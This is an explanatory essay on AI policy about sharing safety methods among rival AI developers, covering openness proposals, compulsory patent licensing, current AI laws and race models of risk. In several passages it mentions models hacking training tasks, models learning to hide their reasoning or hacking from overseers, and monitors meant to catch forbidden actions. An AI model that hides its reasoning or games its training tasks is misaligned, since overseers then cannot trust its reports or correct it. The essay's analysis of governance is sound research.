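Ajeya Cotra makes a practical case for total openness in a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She works at METR, one of the independent testers that OpenAI admitted in November. When she wrote the post, she had just helped produce a report on the risk that AI companies lose control of their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part in the report.

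METR had to decide what it wanted to argue before it knew what the companies would reveal. Every question in its questionnaire needed an obvious connection to that risk. For example, it asked whether the companies' models reasoned in a form that people cannot read, and all four companies said no. But it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, even though the answer might have revealed a danger nobody had thought of. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners if they knew of any unlocked doors.

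Lawyers and communications staff then reviewed each company's answers, which the company could redact as it chose. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss all the material. Once the redactions were complete, METR could consult more people, who raised many points it had missed. In a separate exercise inside a company, one METR employee spent three weeks hiding what he knew from his own manager.

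Cotra argues that total openness would let scientists look first and decide afterwards what mattered, and would make loosely worded rules easier to enforce. For example, many companies say they avoid putting too much pressure on a model's written reasoning during training, because the model might learn to hide its thoughts, but several have trained on that reasoning by accident. If outsiders could watch the training, they could point out such mistakes as they happened. Cotra thinks researchers at rival companies would be especially good at this, since they have the expertise and a motive to speak up. They would also have a motive to exaggerate a competitor's faults, but other people could check their claims against the same evidence.

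Her experience mainly supports giving independent scientists more information. An auditor who could ask anything and consult anyone would solve many of the problems she describes, even if companies shared nothing with rivals. She expects something like this in practice, because total openness would force the world's most powerful companies into "essentially wiping out their ludicrously valuable IP" and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. METR is therefore working towards a more limited system based on outside audits, though she believes anything short of total openness would make it harder to know whether AI systems deserve trust.

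### The critics and the authors' replies

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects to what he calls "forced IP diffusion". He argues that Plan A would weaken property rights and give companies less reason to look for new algorithms, since they would have to publish whatever they found. The AI Futures Project quotes and answers his criticisms in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. The group agrees that openness would sharply reduce the companies' profits in the short run and discourage them from developing algorithms. It wants to discourage this work because nobody can withdraw an algorithm once people have learned it.

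That reply works for algorithms that make models more capable, but the same rule would reduce a company's reward for inventing a safety method. One possible answer is that many more people would do safety research, including academics who do not need to profit from it.

Krier also cites evidence that algorithms have become less important to AI progress relative to computing power. If he is right, publishing them would help a poorer rival less than proponents hope, because it still could not afford the largest training runs. Publication would also harm the leading companies less than Krier fears. Safety methods may not follow the same pattern, since some are cheap to apply, as the experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest.

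Krier also warns that the plan would build an apparatus for monitoring AI that an authoritarian government could abuse, with checks designed mainly to catch countries that break the agreement. Proponents reply that the American government can already commandeer a company or block its exports, and that openness would let the public see what officials see. This reply is reasonable for research but weaker for the monitoring of customers' use of AI, most of which would stay hidden from the public though not necessarily from governments.

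The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* accepts much of the case for openness but doubts that Plan A is an agreement at all. It welcomes the idea that people outside the companies should know how training works, but sees a problem when countries look at the same research and disagree. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that continue to learn after release. Chinese regulators see no problem, while American ones want a ban. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until China gives way. The post points out that international agreements normally set out procedures so that disputes are not decided by raw power.

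A co-author replied in the comments that openness would be an improvement even if governments had to settle disputes case by case, and invited the critic to suggest a better procedure. Safety methods raise the same problem, because total openness would give every developer Rowan's fix, but no procedure exists for deciding whether all of them must use it. An American regulator could require it at home but would have to bargain with China over the other developers.

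The same critic doubts that China would feel enough pressure to sign. The post puts the American lead in models at about eight months and notes that China leads in many other technologies, including industrial robots and batteries. The author conceded that China would have less reason to want an agreement if it caught up, but added that the United States would then have more reason to want one.

### A compulsory licence under the Clean Air Act

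Congress adopted a much narrower way to open technology to rivals in December 1970, a little over a year after the carmakers settled the smog case. Section 308 of the Clean Air Act lets a federal court order a patent owner to license an invention to a company that needs it to meet pollution standards for new industrial plants, hazardous air pollutants or new motor vehicles.

*Mandatory licensing* (2018), a section of the US Code, sets several conditions. The owner must be using the patent or intend it for public or commercial use. The invention must be necessary for compliance and not otherwise reasonably available, and there must be no reasonable alternative. Finally, the lack of a licence must risk substantially reducing competition or creating a monopoly.

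A company that wants a licence must first try to buy one. If it fails, it can petition the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory Patent Licenses* (1994), the petition must include a copy of the patent, a proposed licence and an account of the company's attempts to reach a deal. If the EPA finds that the case meets every condition, it may apply to the attorney general, who may certify the case to a federal district court. The court holds a hearing and decides whether to order a licence and on what terms.

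Each application for a licence covers one patent. The owner can still license the invention to others, and the licensee may use it only in the United States and only as far as compliance requires. The licence ends when it is no longer needed. The owner receives a "reasonable royalty", according to the EPA's explanation in the Federal Register (1994).

Suppose Congress required every company selling AI agents to use a monitor that catches 90 per cent of forbidden actions, and let courts order patent holders to license such monitors. Alder has patented the only monitor that good and will not license it to its rival Cedar. Cedar shows that it has made a fair offer and that nothing else meets the standard. The court orders a licence and sets the royalty at 2 per cent of the $500 million a year that Cedar earns from agents, or $10 million a year.

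If Alder had expected to gain $60 million a year by keeping Cedar out of the market, the order leaves it $50 million a year worse off. *Compulsory Patent Licenses and Environmental Protection*, a 1993 article in a Tulane University law journal, notes that an inventor may profit more from driving out competitors than from any royalty they would pay. The article also discusses the main objection, that inventors may not recover their research costs and so may do less research. Some critics doubt that judges can choose a fair price, and the article responds that judges already set reasonable royalties in patent infringement cases.

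It is unclear whether anyone has ever obtained a licence under section 308. The EPA wrote its detailed rules 24 years after Congress passed the section, and did so because the North American Free Trade Agreement required the change. It received only three comments on its draft, all from people worried that the agency might use the power for patents with little connection to air pollution.

The power to order patent licensing can have an effect even if it is never used. The Tulane article argues that it lets the EPA base a standard on a patented technology, because a polluter can no longer claim that the patent makes the technology unavailable. The possibility of a court order may also persuade an owner to agree on a price. For AI, though, Congress would first have to write the standard, because without a legal requirement to use a good monitor, Cedar would have no grounds for a petition.

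### Why trade secrets are harder to license

Section 308 applies only to patents, which suit compulsory licensing because the invention is already public. An inventor who applies for a patent has to explain how to reproduce the invention, so Cedar could read Alder's patent before going to court. In return, the inventor receives a temporary right to stop others from using the invention, and a court that orders a licence only has to lift that right for one more user.

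A trade secret is protected because outsiders do not know it, so Cedar could not attach a copy to a petition and might not even know that the method existed. The court would have to order Alder to reveal the method and perhaps to teach Cedar's engineers how to use it. If a patent licence expires, Cedar must stop using the invention, but its engineers would still know a training recipe after their right to use it ended.

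Much of what a rival needs to use a safety method is in this second category, including datasets, settings and staff experience. Some methods may not qualify for patents, since American courts reject patents on abstract ideas, including many mathematical procedures. Even if Alder patented its training method, it would have trouble discovering that a rival had secretly used it, which gives Alder more reason to keep the method secret. A law that imposed licences only on patents would add to that reason, because a company could avoid the law by not applying for a patent.

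If a law forced companies to reveal trade secrets, the US government might have to compensate the companies. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. The case concerned data that Monsanto had submitted to get its pesticides approved. The government might owe compensation if it broke a legal promise to keep the data confidential. It owed nothing for data submitted after Congress had announced that officials might disclose the data or use it to assess a competitor's product, because Monsanto had accepted those terms in return for permission to sell its pesticides.

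Congress could therefore try to make openness a condition of approval for future AI models, and pay for methods that companies had already developed in secret. Even that might fail in court. In a 2015 case about raisin farmers, the Supreme Court refused to treat the ordinary right to sell a product as a special benefit that the government could exchange for property. Much could depend on whether judges thought selling a frontier model was an ordinary right, like selling raisins, or a special benefit, like selling a pesticide.

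Pesticide law is also the nearest American precedent for making one company's safety work available to another. After a period of exclusive use, a later applicant can rely on an earlier company's test data if it offers to pay. An arbitrator sets the price if the two cannot agree. The law protects manufacturing processes more strongly than information about a product's dangers, and AI laws tend to make the same distinction.

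### What current AI laws require

| Measure | What developers disclose | Who receives it | Must a safety method reach a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, reports on new models, serious incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | The public sees the framework and model reports, with redactions; a state emergency office receives the rest | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework and serious incidents | The public sees the framework, with redactions; a state office receives incident reports | No |
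| EU Code of Practice | A detailed safety framework, reports on models and serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office; the public may receive summaries | No |

A *safety framework* is a document in which a company explains how it tests its models for serious dangers and what it does about them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow one. It also requires them to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

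New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties and give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Both states' laws require developers to report risk information to officials and publish general descriptions of their safety methods, but neither requires officials to share a company's methods with its competitors.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but following it helps a developer show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories give the AI Office much more detail than they publish, including how they have reduced the risks of a particular model. The Code encourages but does not require companies to cooperate, for instance by sharing ways of testing models. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, so the AI Office could not simply forward one company's account of a safeguard to another.

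In Congress, Representative Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act would have companies disclose more about incidents and automated AI research, but none of its reported provisions would give rivals the right to receive a company's safety methods.

Legislators could still build a duty to share on these laws. A company that redacts a document under SB 53 has to describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. An inspector with the power to read the full versions could find methods that the public ones omit. But the company needs to keep only what it wrote in those documents, which could describe a method too briefly to be much help.

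### How an authority could find a withheld method

To enforce a duty to share, an authority would have to find methods that companies had not reported, and it could do so by looking for unexplained improvements. If a company's models hacked 12 per cent of their training tasks last year and 1 per cent this year, an inspector could ask what had changed. The company might have found a new method, but it might also have changed the tasks or taught its models to hide the hacking.

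Inspectors could also examine the training records. If they checked a random 5 per cent of Rowan's experiments, and the fix took 40 experiments to develop, the chance that the sample included at least one of the 40 would be about 87 per cent. But an inspector who sees one experiment may not recognise it as part of a safety breakthrough. If inspectors recognised only one in ten of the relevant experiments they saw, the chance of discovery would fall to about 18 per cent. Inspectors who understood the research would help more than better access, but they are expensive to hire. Under total research transparency, thousands of outsiders could join the search, including researchers at rival companies.

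Employees who developed a method would be another source, since they know it exists. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of that law. It would not clearly cover an employee who reported that a company was withholding a remedy from its competitors, because no law yet requires the company to share it. A new duty to share would need its own protection for whistleblowers.

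The penalty would have to reflect how often companies escape detection. If keeping a method secret is worth $50 million to a company and the chance of being caught is 18 per cent, a company that cares only about money will keep it secret unless the fine exceeds about $280 million. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

### Relabelling safety work

A company could also avoid the duty by calling a safety method something else. Rowan's fix reduces reward hacking but also produces better software, so Rowan could classify it as a product quality improvement. If governments paid for safety methods, companies would instead have an incentive to label other work as safety. Krier and Plan A agree that safety and capability research do not separate neatly, so even an honest company could struggle to classify its work.

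The law could base the duty to report on a method's effect, not its stated purpose. It might require a company to report any change to training that cuts a dangerous behaviour by at least half on a set of official tests. Rowan would then have to report its fix, whatever the company called it. But Rowan could avoid the duty by introducing the fix gradually, reducing hacking from 12 per cent to 7, then 4, 2.3 and 1.3, so that no single step cut the rate by half. The authority could respond by measuring the total change over a year. It could also run the tests itself, so that Rowan could not avoid the duty by declining to measure.

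A rule based on effects would also cover much of a company's most valuable product research. OpenAI, for example, would have had to share its work on training models with human feedback if the official tests had measured harmful or false answers. Legislators could limit the tests to catastrophic dangers such as scheming, but those are the hardest to measure.

Total research transparency avoids most of this problem, because a company gains nothing by relabelling a method if it has to publish both kinds. But Plan A still keeps some training data and settings secret, so a company could move the valuable part of a method into the closed store. That part may be small, like the file of about 2,400 examples in the study by Chen and colleagues. If a company classified such a file as protected data, the public would see the code that used it but not the examples that made the method work. AI systems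 could inspect the closed store and report what they found, if people trusted them to do so honestly.

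## Whether sharing lowers the risk of a race

Even if a law got rivals to share their safety methods, everyone could be in as much danger as before, because companies with safer models may decide to develop AI faster.

Two developers are racing to build a very powerful AI system, and the danger comes from whichever system is finished first. The leader has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and its system would carry a 10 per cent risk of disaster. The rival has a 40 per cent chance, and its system would carry a 20 per cent risk. The expected risk is

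0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%

If the leader shares the method that makes its system safer and nothing else changes, the expected risk falls to 10 per cent, whoever wins. But if both companies respond by cutting their testing to save time, until each system carries a 15 per cent risk, the expected risk is higher than it was before sharing.

To find the break-even point, let *p* be the leader's chance of winning, *a* its risk and *b* the rival's higher risk. Before sharing, the expected risk is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. After sharing, both carry the risk *a*, plus an amount *x* that they add by speeding up. The two are equal when

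*x* = (1 − *p*)(*b* − *a*)

Here that is 0.4 × 10, or 4 percentage points. If the leader had a 90 per cent chance of winning, an increase of 1 point would cancel the benefit. The increase needed to cancel the benefit is therefore largest when the rival is both dangerous and likely to win.

The result also depends on the assumption that only the winner's system is dangerous. If either developer could cause a disaster, as in the earlier example of five developers, and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 28 per cent before sharing and 19 per cent after it. If both then speed up until each carries a 15 per cent risk, the chance rises to 27.75 per cent, which is still very slightly lower than before sharing.

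### Knowing more about a rival

A *race model* is a mathematical model of developers who trade safety against speed while competing to be first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an early one. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

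A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors compared three cases that differ in what the teams know about their capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1.5, their formulas give a 25 per cent risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk rises to 50 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and to about 52 per cent if each also knows the other's.

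When everyone knows everything, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the runner-up. Its safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a close rival takes few precautions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later found in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023) that revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower risk, depending on what the states learn about the gap between them.

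The result concerns information about capabilities, so it does not show that sharing safety methods is dangerous. It is still indirectly relevant, because a method such as human feedback can help a rival catch up. If the leader is ahead by 0.6 and enmity is 1, its safety level is 0.6, which means a 40 per cent risk. If a shared method halves that lead, the risk rises to 70 per cent. However, Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing discoveries as a way to reduce enmity. If enmity halves too, the risk returns to 40 per cent.

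### When better safety leads to more risk-taking

The political scientist Robert Trager and several co-authors modelled the problem more directly, and the group Modeling Cooperation turned their work into an interactive tool. The group's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a scenario in which a breakthrough makes many AI systems safer with little loss of performance. Every company and government learns of it, but several years later the systems in use are as risky as before.

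*Risk compensation*, the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer, can offset the benefit of sharing safety breakthroughs. Seat belts and bicycle helmets still protect people on balance, even if some drivers and cyclists become less careful. Competition can make the effect much stronger, because a developer that gives up some of the added safety for better performance may win customers from one that doesn't.

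The effect of sharing a safety method depends on how much performance a developer has been giving up for safety. A careful company may be holding back a more capable model because it is too dangerous. The method makes that model less dangerous, so the company may release it. A company that cares little about safety has probably already pushed performance until further gains are too expensive. It has little performance left to gain, so the method reduces its risk.

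Small safety improvements may therefore do little to lower the risk among fairly careful developers, while a large one can lead them all to raise performance to its limit, after which further safety improvements lower the risk. Modeling Cooperation adds that total risk would rise on net only under quite restrictive assumptions, and that this is very unlikely in practice. But the model leaves out safety methods that help researchers raise the performance limit itself, as human feedback arguably did.

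*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about competing states, reaches a similar result. In its model, each state's knowledge grows partly by chance, and each state decides when to deploy a technology and whether to choose a more powerful version or a safer one. Once a technology is safe enough, making it safer always lowers the total risk. Below that point, better safety can tempt states to deploy versions they would otherwise have avoided.

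Bitter rivals reach that point sooner because they are already willing to deploy dangerous versions, while friendlier rivals need a bigger improvement in safety before they deploy them. A safety method might therefore do more good when shared between bitter rivals, though they are less likely to share one.

### Gan's three developers

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has put numbers on a similar race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The danger at any moment is

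λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *v*] × e^(−*S*)

where λ is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet, *F* is capability and *v* is how fast capability is growing. The term *h* is the danger of having a model that capable at all, and it accumulates every month. The term *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger model. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers by the same proportion.

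According to Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), adding the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, to *S* halves the danger at every later moment. With Gan's numbers, a developer adds 0.086 a month, so halving the danger takes about eight months. A rival that received eight months' worth of findings that were new to it would halve its own danger at once, provided it kept to the same pace.

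The three racing developers each spend half of their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the common rule that was best for the group, they would finish in 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 6 per cent.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then adjusted the value of a head start so that racing companies would choose to spend half their computing power on research. Only the 69 months and the 6 per cent are results. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent.

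The racers go so fast because a company that delays lowers the danger for all three but could lose the commercial prize to a rival. In the main case, a racing company accepts another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much danger as the three would require if they decided together.

Gan does not model the sharing of safety methods, but he tests a rough substitute, in which each month of safety research produces more knowledge. If safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive and nobody changes pace, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 63 per cent. But the companies respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements he tried, the faster race cancelled between 26 and 34 per cent of the safety gain. If the two companies in the opening example lost a third of the benefit of sharing in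 this way, their expected risk would be about 11.3 per cent, still below the 14 per cent they would face without sharing.

More productive safety research can slow the race as well as speed it up. When safety research is a quarter less productive than in the main case, the companies put 95 per cent of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe is 89 per cent. If productivity rises from there to the main-case level, they slow down, because a month of delay now improves safety enough to be worthwhile. Beyond a certain point, so little danger remains that another month of delay improves safety less, and they speed up again.

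Having fewer competitors lowers the risk more than a modest improvement in safety research does. With two companies racing instead of three, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53 per cent. This favours arrangements such as OpenAI's assist clause, under which one competitor would drop out. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

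They also find that giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but that the effect on danger reverses once the market passes a critical size. Above that size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. A free safety method saves a company staff and computing power, so it may act partly like extra resources, and its effect on danger could depend on market size in the same way.

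### When safety progress slows the race

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that faster safety progress can make companies more willing to wait, so risk compensation is not the only possible response. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to develop AI and can pause at any time. The level of capability that is safe rises at a fixed rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible whenever the more capable firm is above that level.

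When safety progresses faster, a firm whose capability exceeds the threshold has a shorter wait for safety to catch up. If its capability is six units above the threshold and the threshold rises by half a unit a month, the wait is 12 months. At three quarters of a unit a month, it is eight. Faster progress also widens the range of conditions in which firms can sustain a safe pace and narrows the range in which they race. It does not eliminate racing, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop.

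Greater danger above the threshold also encourages restraint, so a method that only reduced this danger would make restraint less likely. For example, a monitor that limits the damage from a model nobody fully understands might make it more attractive to run ahead. A method that lets researchers establish sooner that a stronger model is safe would instead raise the threshold faster and encourage waiting.

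The model gives both firms the same threshold, which in effect assumes that they already share whatever safety knowledge exists. It includes no comparison with the case where each firm keeps its methods secret. In the model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by researchers at MIT and Columbia, examines whether two firms can stop racing when they are unsure of each other. The paper defines transparency as how quickly a firm learns that its rival has stopped, and trust as how strongly it believes the rival is rational. With little trust, neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms rarely race forever.

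Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, highlighted a complication in the work in his newsletter (*Import AI 468*): at moderate levels of trust, faster news can at first make an early stop harder to sustain, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for confirmation before it stops too. If news travels faster still, stopping early becomes sustainable again.

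This result also concerns watching a rival, not receiving its safety methods. Sharing a costly method could increase trust by showing that a company takes the danger seriously, but the model does not include that step.

### Sharing capability research

Gan's most favourable result for openness concerns capability research. If every developer publishes its capability findings immediately and completely, all of them work from the same frontier and none can get ahead by working faster. Each company's research also makes every other company's models more dangerous, so each takes the whole industry's danger into account. In Gan's model, the developers therefore slow to the pace of the common rule.

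That does not directly test the sharing of safety methods, because Gan holds every company's safety effort at 5 per cent of its computing power. If companies published only their safety methods, the first to finish could still win the prize, so the main reason to race would remain. Total research transparency would come closer to his assumption, but he notes that a delay in publishing gives the inventor a head start and that keeping any research private restores some of the competition. He also leaves out foreign rivals who could use the published findings.

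In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques plausibly good for both present and future generations. He is more wary of opening capability research, because publishing source code and scientific findings could bring competitors so close together that none could win the race while using a safety method that took time or limited performance.

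Suppose the leader is six months ahead and needs four months to make its system safe. It can take the four months and still finish first. If publishing its capability research cuts the lead to two months, it has to skip the safety work or risk losing. But if a rival shares a method that reduces the safety work to one month, the leader can do that work and still finish first, even with the shorter lead.

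Bostrom and Gan disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of openness. Partial openness can leave companies close together with something still to win, while in Gan's ideal case no company can get ahead. A real policy would probably fall somewhere in between, where Bostrom's concern applies more directly.

### Whether companies would do less safety research

In most of the main race models, companies do not choose how much safety research to do, so the models are of little use for predicting whether a duty to share would discourage that research.

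| Model | What developers choose | Where safety knowledge comes from | What becomes open or shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How many precautions to take | Not included | Knowledge of capabilities |
| Trager and co-authors, as described by Modeling Cooperation | How much safety to trade for performance | An improvement that reaches everyone | Safety knowledge |
| Gan | How much computing power to spend on capability research | A fixed safety effort | Capability findings |
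| Fudenberg and Koh | How fast to develop | A common threshold that rises at a fixed rate | Each firm's progress, unless it is hidden |

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide their resources between speed and safety, but they do not choose whether to publish a method or keep it secret.

A hypothetical safety project costs $50 million. If it succeeds, the company expects to save $30 million from fewer accidents and earn $40 million by selling a safer product than its rivals, so the project is worth doing if the company can keep the method to itself. If it must share the method, it loses the $40 million but saves another $10 million, because a rival's accident is less likely to damage the whole industry. The total benefit falls to $40 million, so the company would drop the project unless somebody paid it at least $10 million.

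Bostrom explains why companies that share their research would still have some incentive to do it. Competitors need time to copy an idea, so its inventor profits in the meantime. A company also has to do research of its own to understand other people's. Many talented researchers prefer employers that let them publish, because publications build their reputations. He was writing about AI research in general, but these reasons apply to safety research too.

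He also distinguishes a rule that binds every company from one company's decision to share. A rule reduces what every company can earn from its ideas, while voluntary sharing by one company leaves the others free to profit from theirs. In some economic models, even voluntary sharing can discourage research by displacing work that others would have funded.

Pooling results has the opposite effect, because companies stop repeating one another's work. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, models a race in which sharing lets two competitors spend less and still learn as quickly as they would separately. It does not model spending on safety.

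Gan's formula can show how these two effects might balance. A developer working alone for a year adds about 1.03 to its safety knowledge, which cuts its later danger to 36 per cent of what it would have been. If it also receives the findings of two similar rivals, and half of each rival's findings are new to it, its knowledge grows by 2.06 and the danger falls to about 13 per cent. If the duty to share makes all three learn half as much, its knowledge grows by only 1.03, the same as when it worked alone. In this example, sharing reduces the danger more than secrecy does unless it cuts what each company learns from its own research by more than half.

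The case for sharing would be weaker if the three companies had mostly found the same things, since each would receive little that was new. It would be stronger if joint funding kept their research from shrinking. If five companies each contributed $10 million to the hypothetical $50 million project, each would gain $40 million from it.

### Who should help whom

Developers differ in how careful they are, so it may matter who receives a method. Suppose the leader in the opening example is careful and its rival is careless. The rival applies the shared method badly, and its risk falls only from 20 to 16 per cent. If the method also improves the rival's products, its chance of winning rises. Sharing then increases the expected risk once the careless company's chance of winning exceeds two thirds, because

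10% + 2/3 × (16% − 10%) = 14%

Now suppose the careless company discovers a method and gives it to the careful one. The careful company's risk falls from 10 to 5 per cent and its chance of winning rises from 60 to 70 per cent. The expected risk is then 9.5 per cent, even though the careless company is as dangerous as before.

This suggests that knowledge that speeds up development should flow only from careless developers to careful ones. A pure safety method, however, can do the most good where the danger is greatest. Work by Trager and colleagues strengthens the case for giving such a method to a careless company, which may already be going as fast as it can. But such a company may not bother with a method that takes any money or effort, so the best methods to share would be cheap and easy to apply. The companies would also have to agree on who is careless, and each is likely to consider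 itself careful.

Helping a follower catch up can raise or lower the danger, even if the follower is no less careful than the leader. According to Stafford and colleagues, a follower that is far behind or not very hostile tends to avoid the riskiest technology, so closing the gap makes the race more dangerous. A hostile follower that is only slightly behind may cut corners because it sees no other way to win, so helping it catch up lowers the danger.

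*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human participants, offers some support for the second case. Participants chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind, at three levels of maximum risk. Falling behind led them to make unsafe choices. But the risk in the experiment fell only on the person who took it, while an AI disaster would also harm a company's rivals and the public.

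A leader could also ask for something in return for sharing. In Stafford and Trager's model of a race, the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. They compare this deal with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and receive help with civilian nuclear power. Critics of the treaty worry that such help has spread knowledge useful for weapons.

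A leader can offer to share its knowledge if the follower stops racing. When the prize for winning is large, this bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. It can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. Sharing knowledge has an advantage over paying the follower to stay out, because the follower keeps learning and can rejoin the race if the leader breaks its promise. The leader would do better to share its methods in stages, because a follower that received them all at the start could carry on racing.
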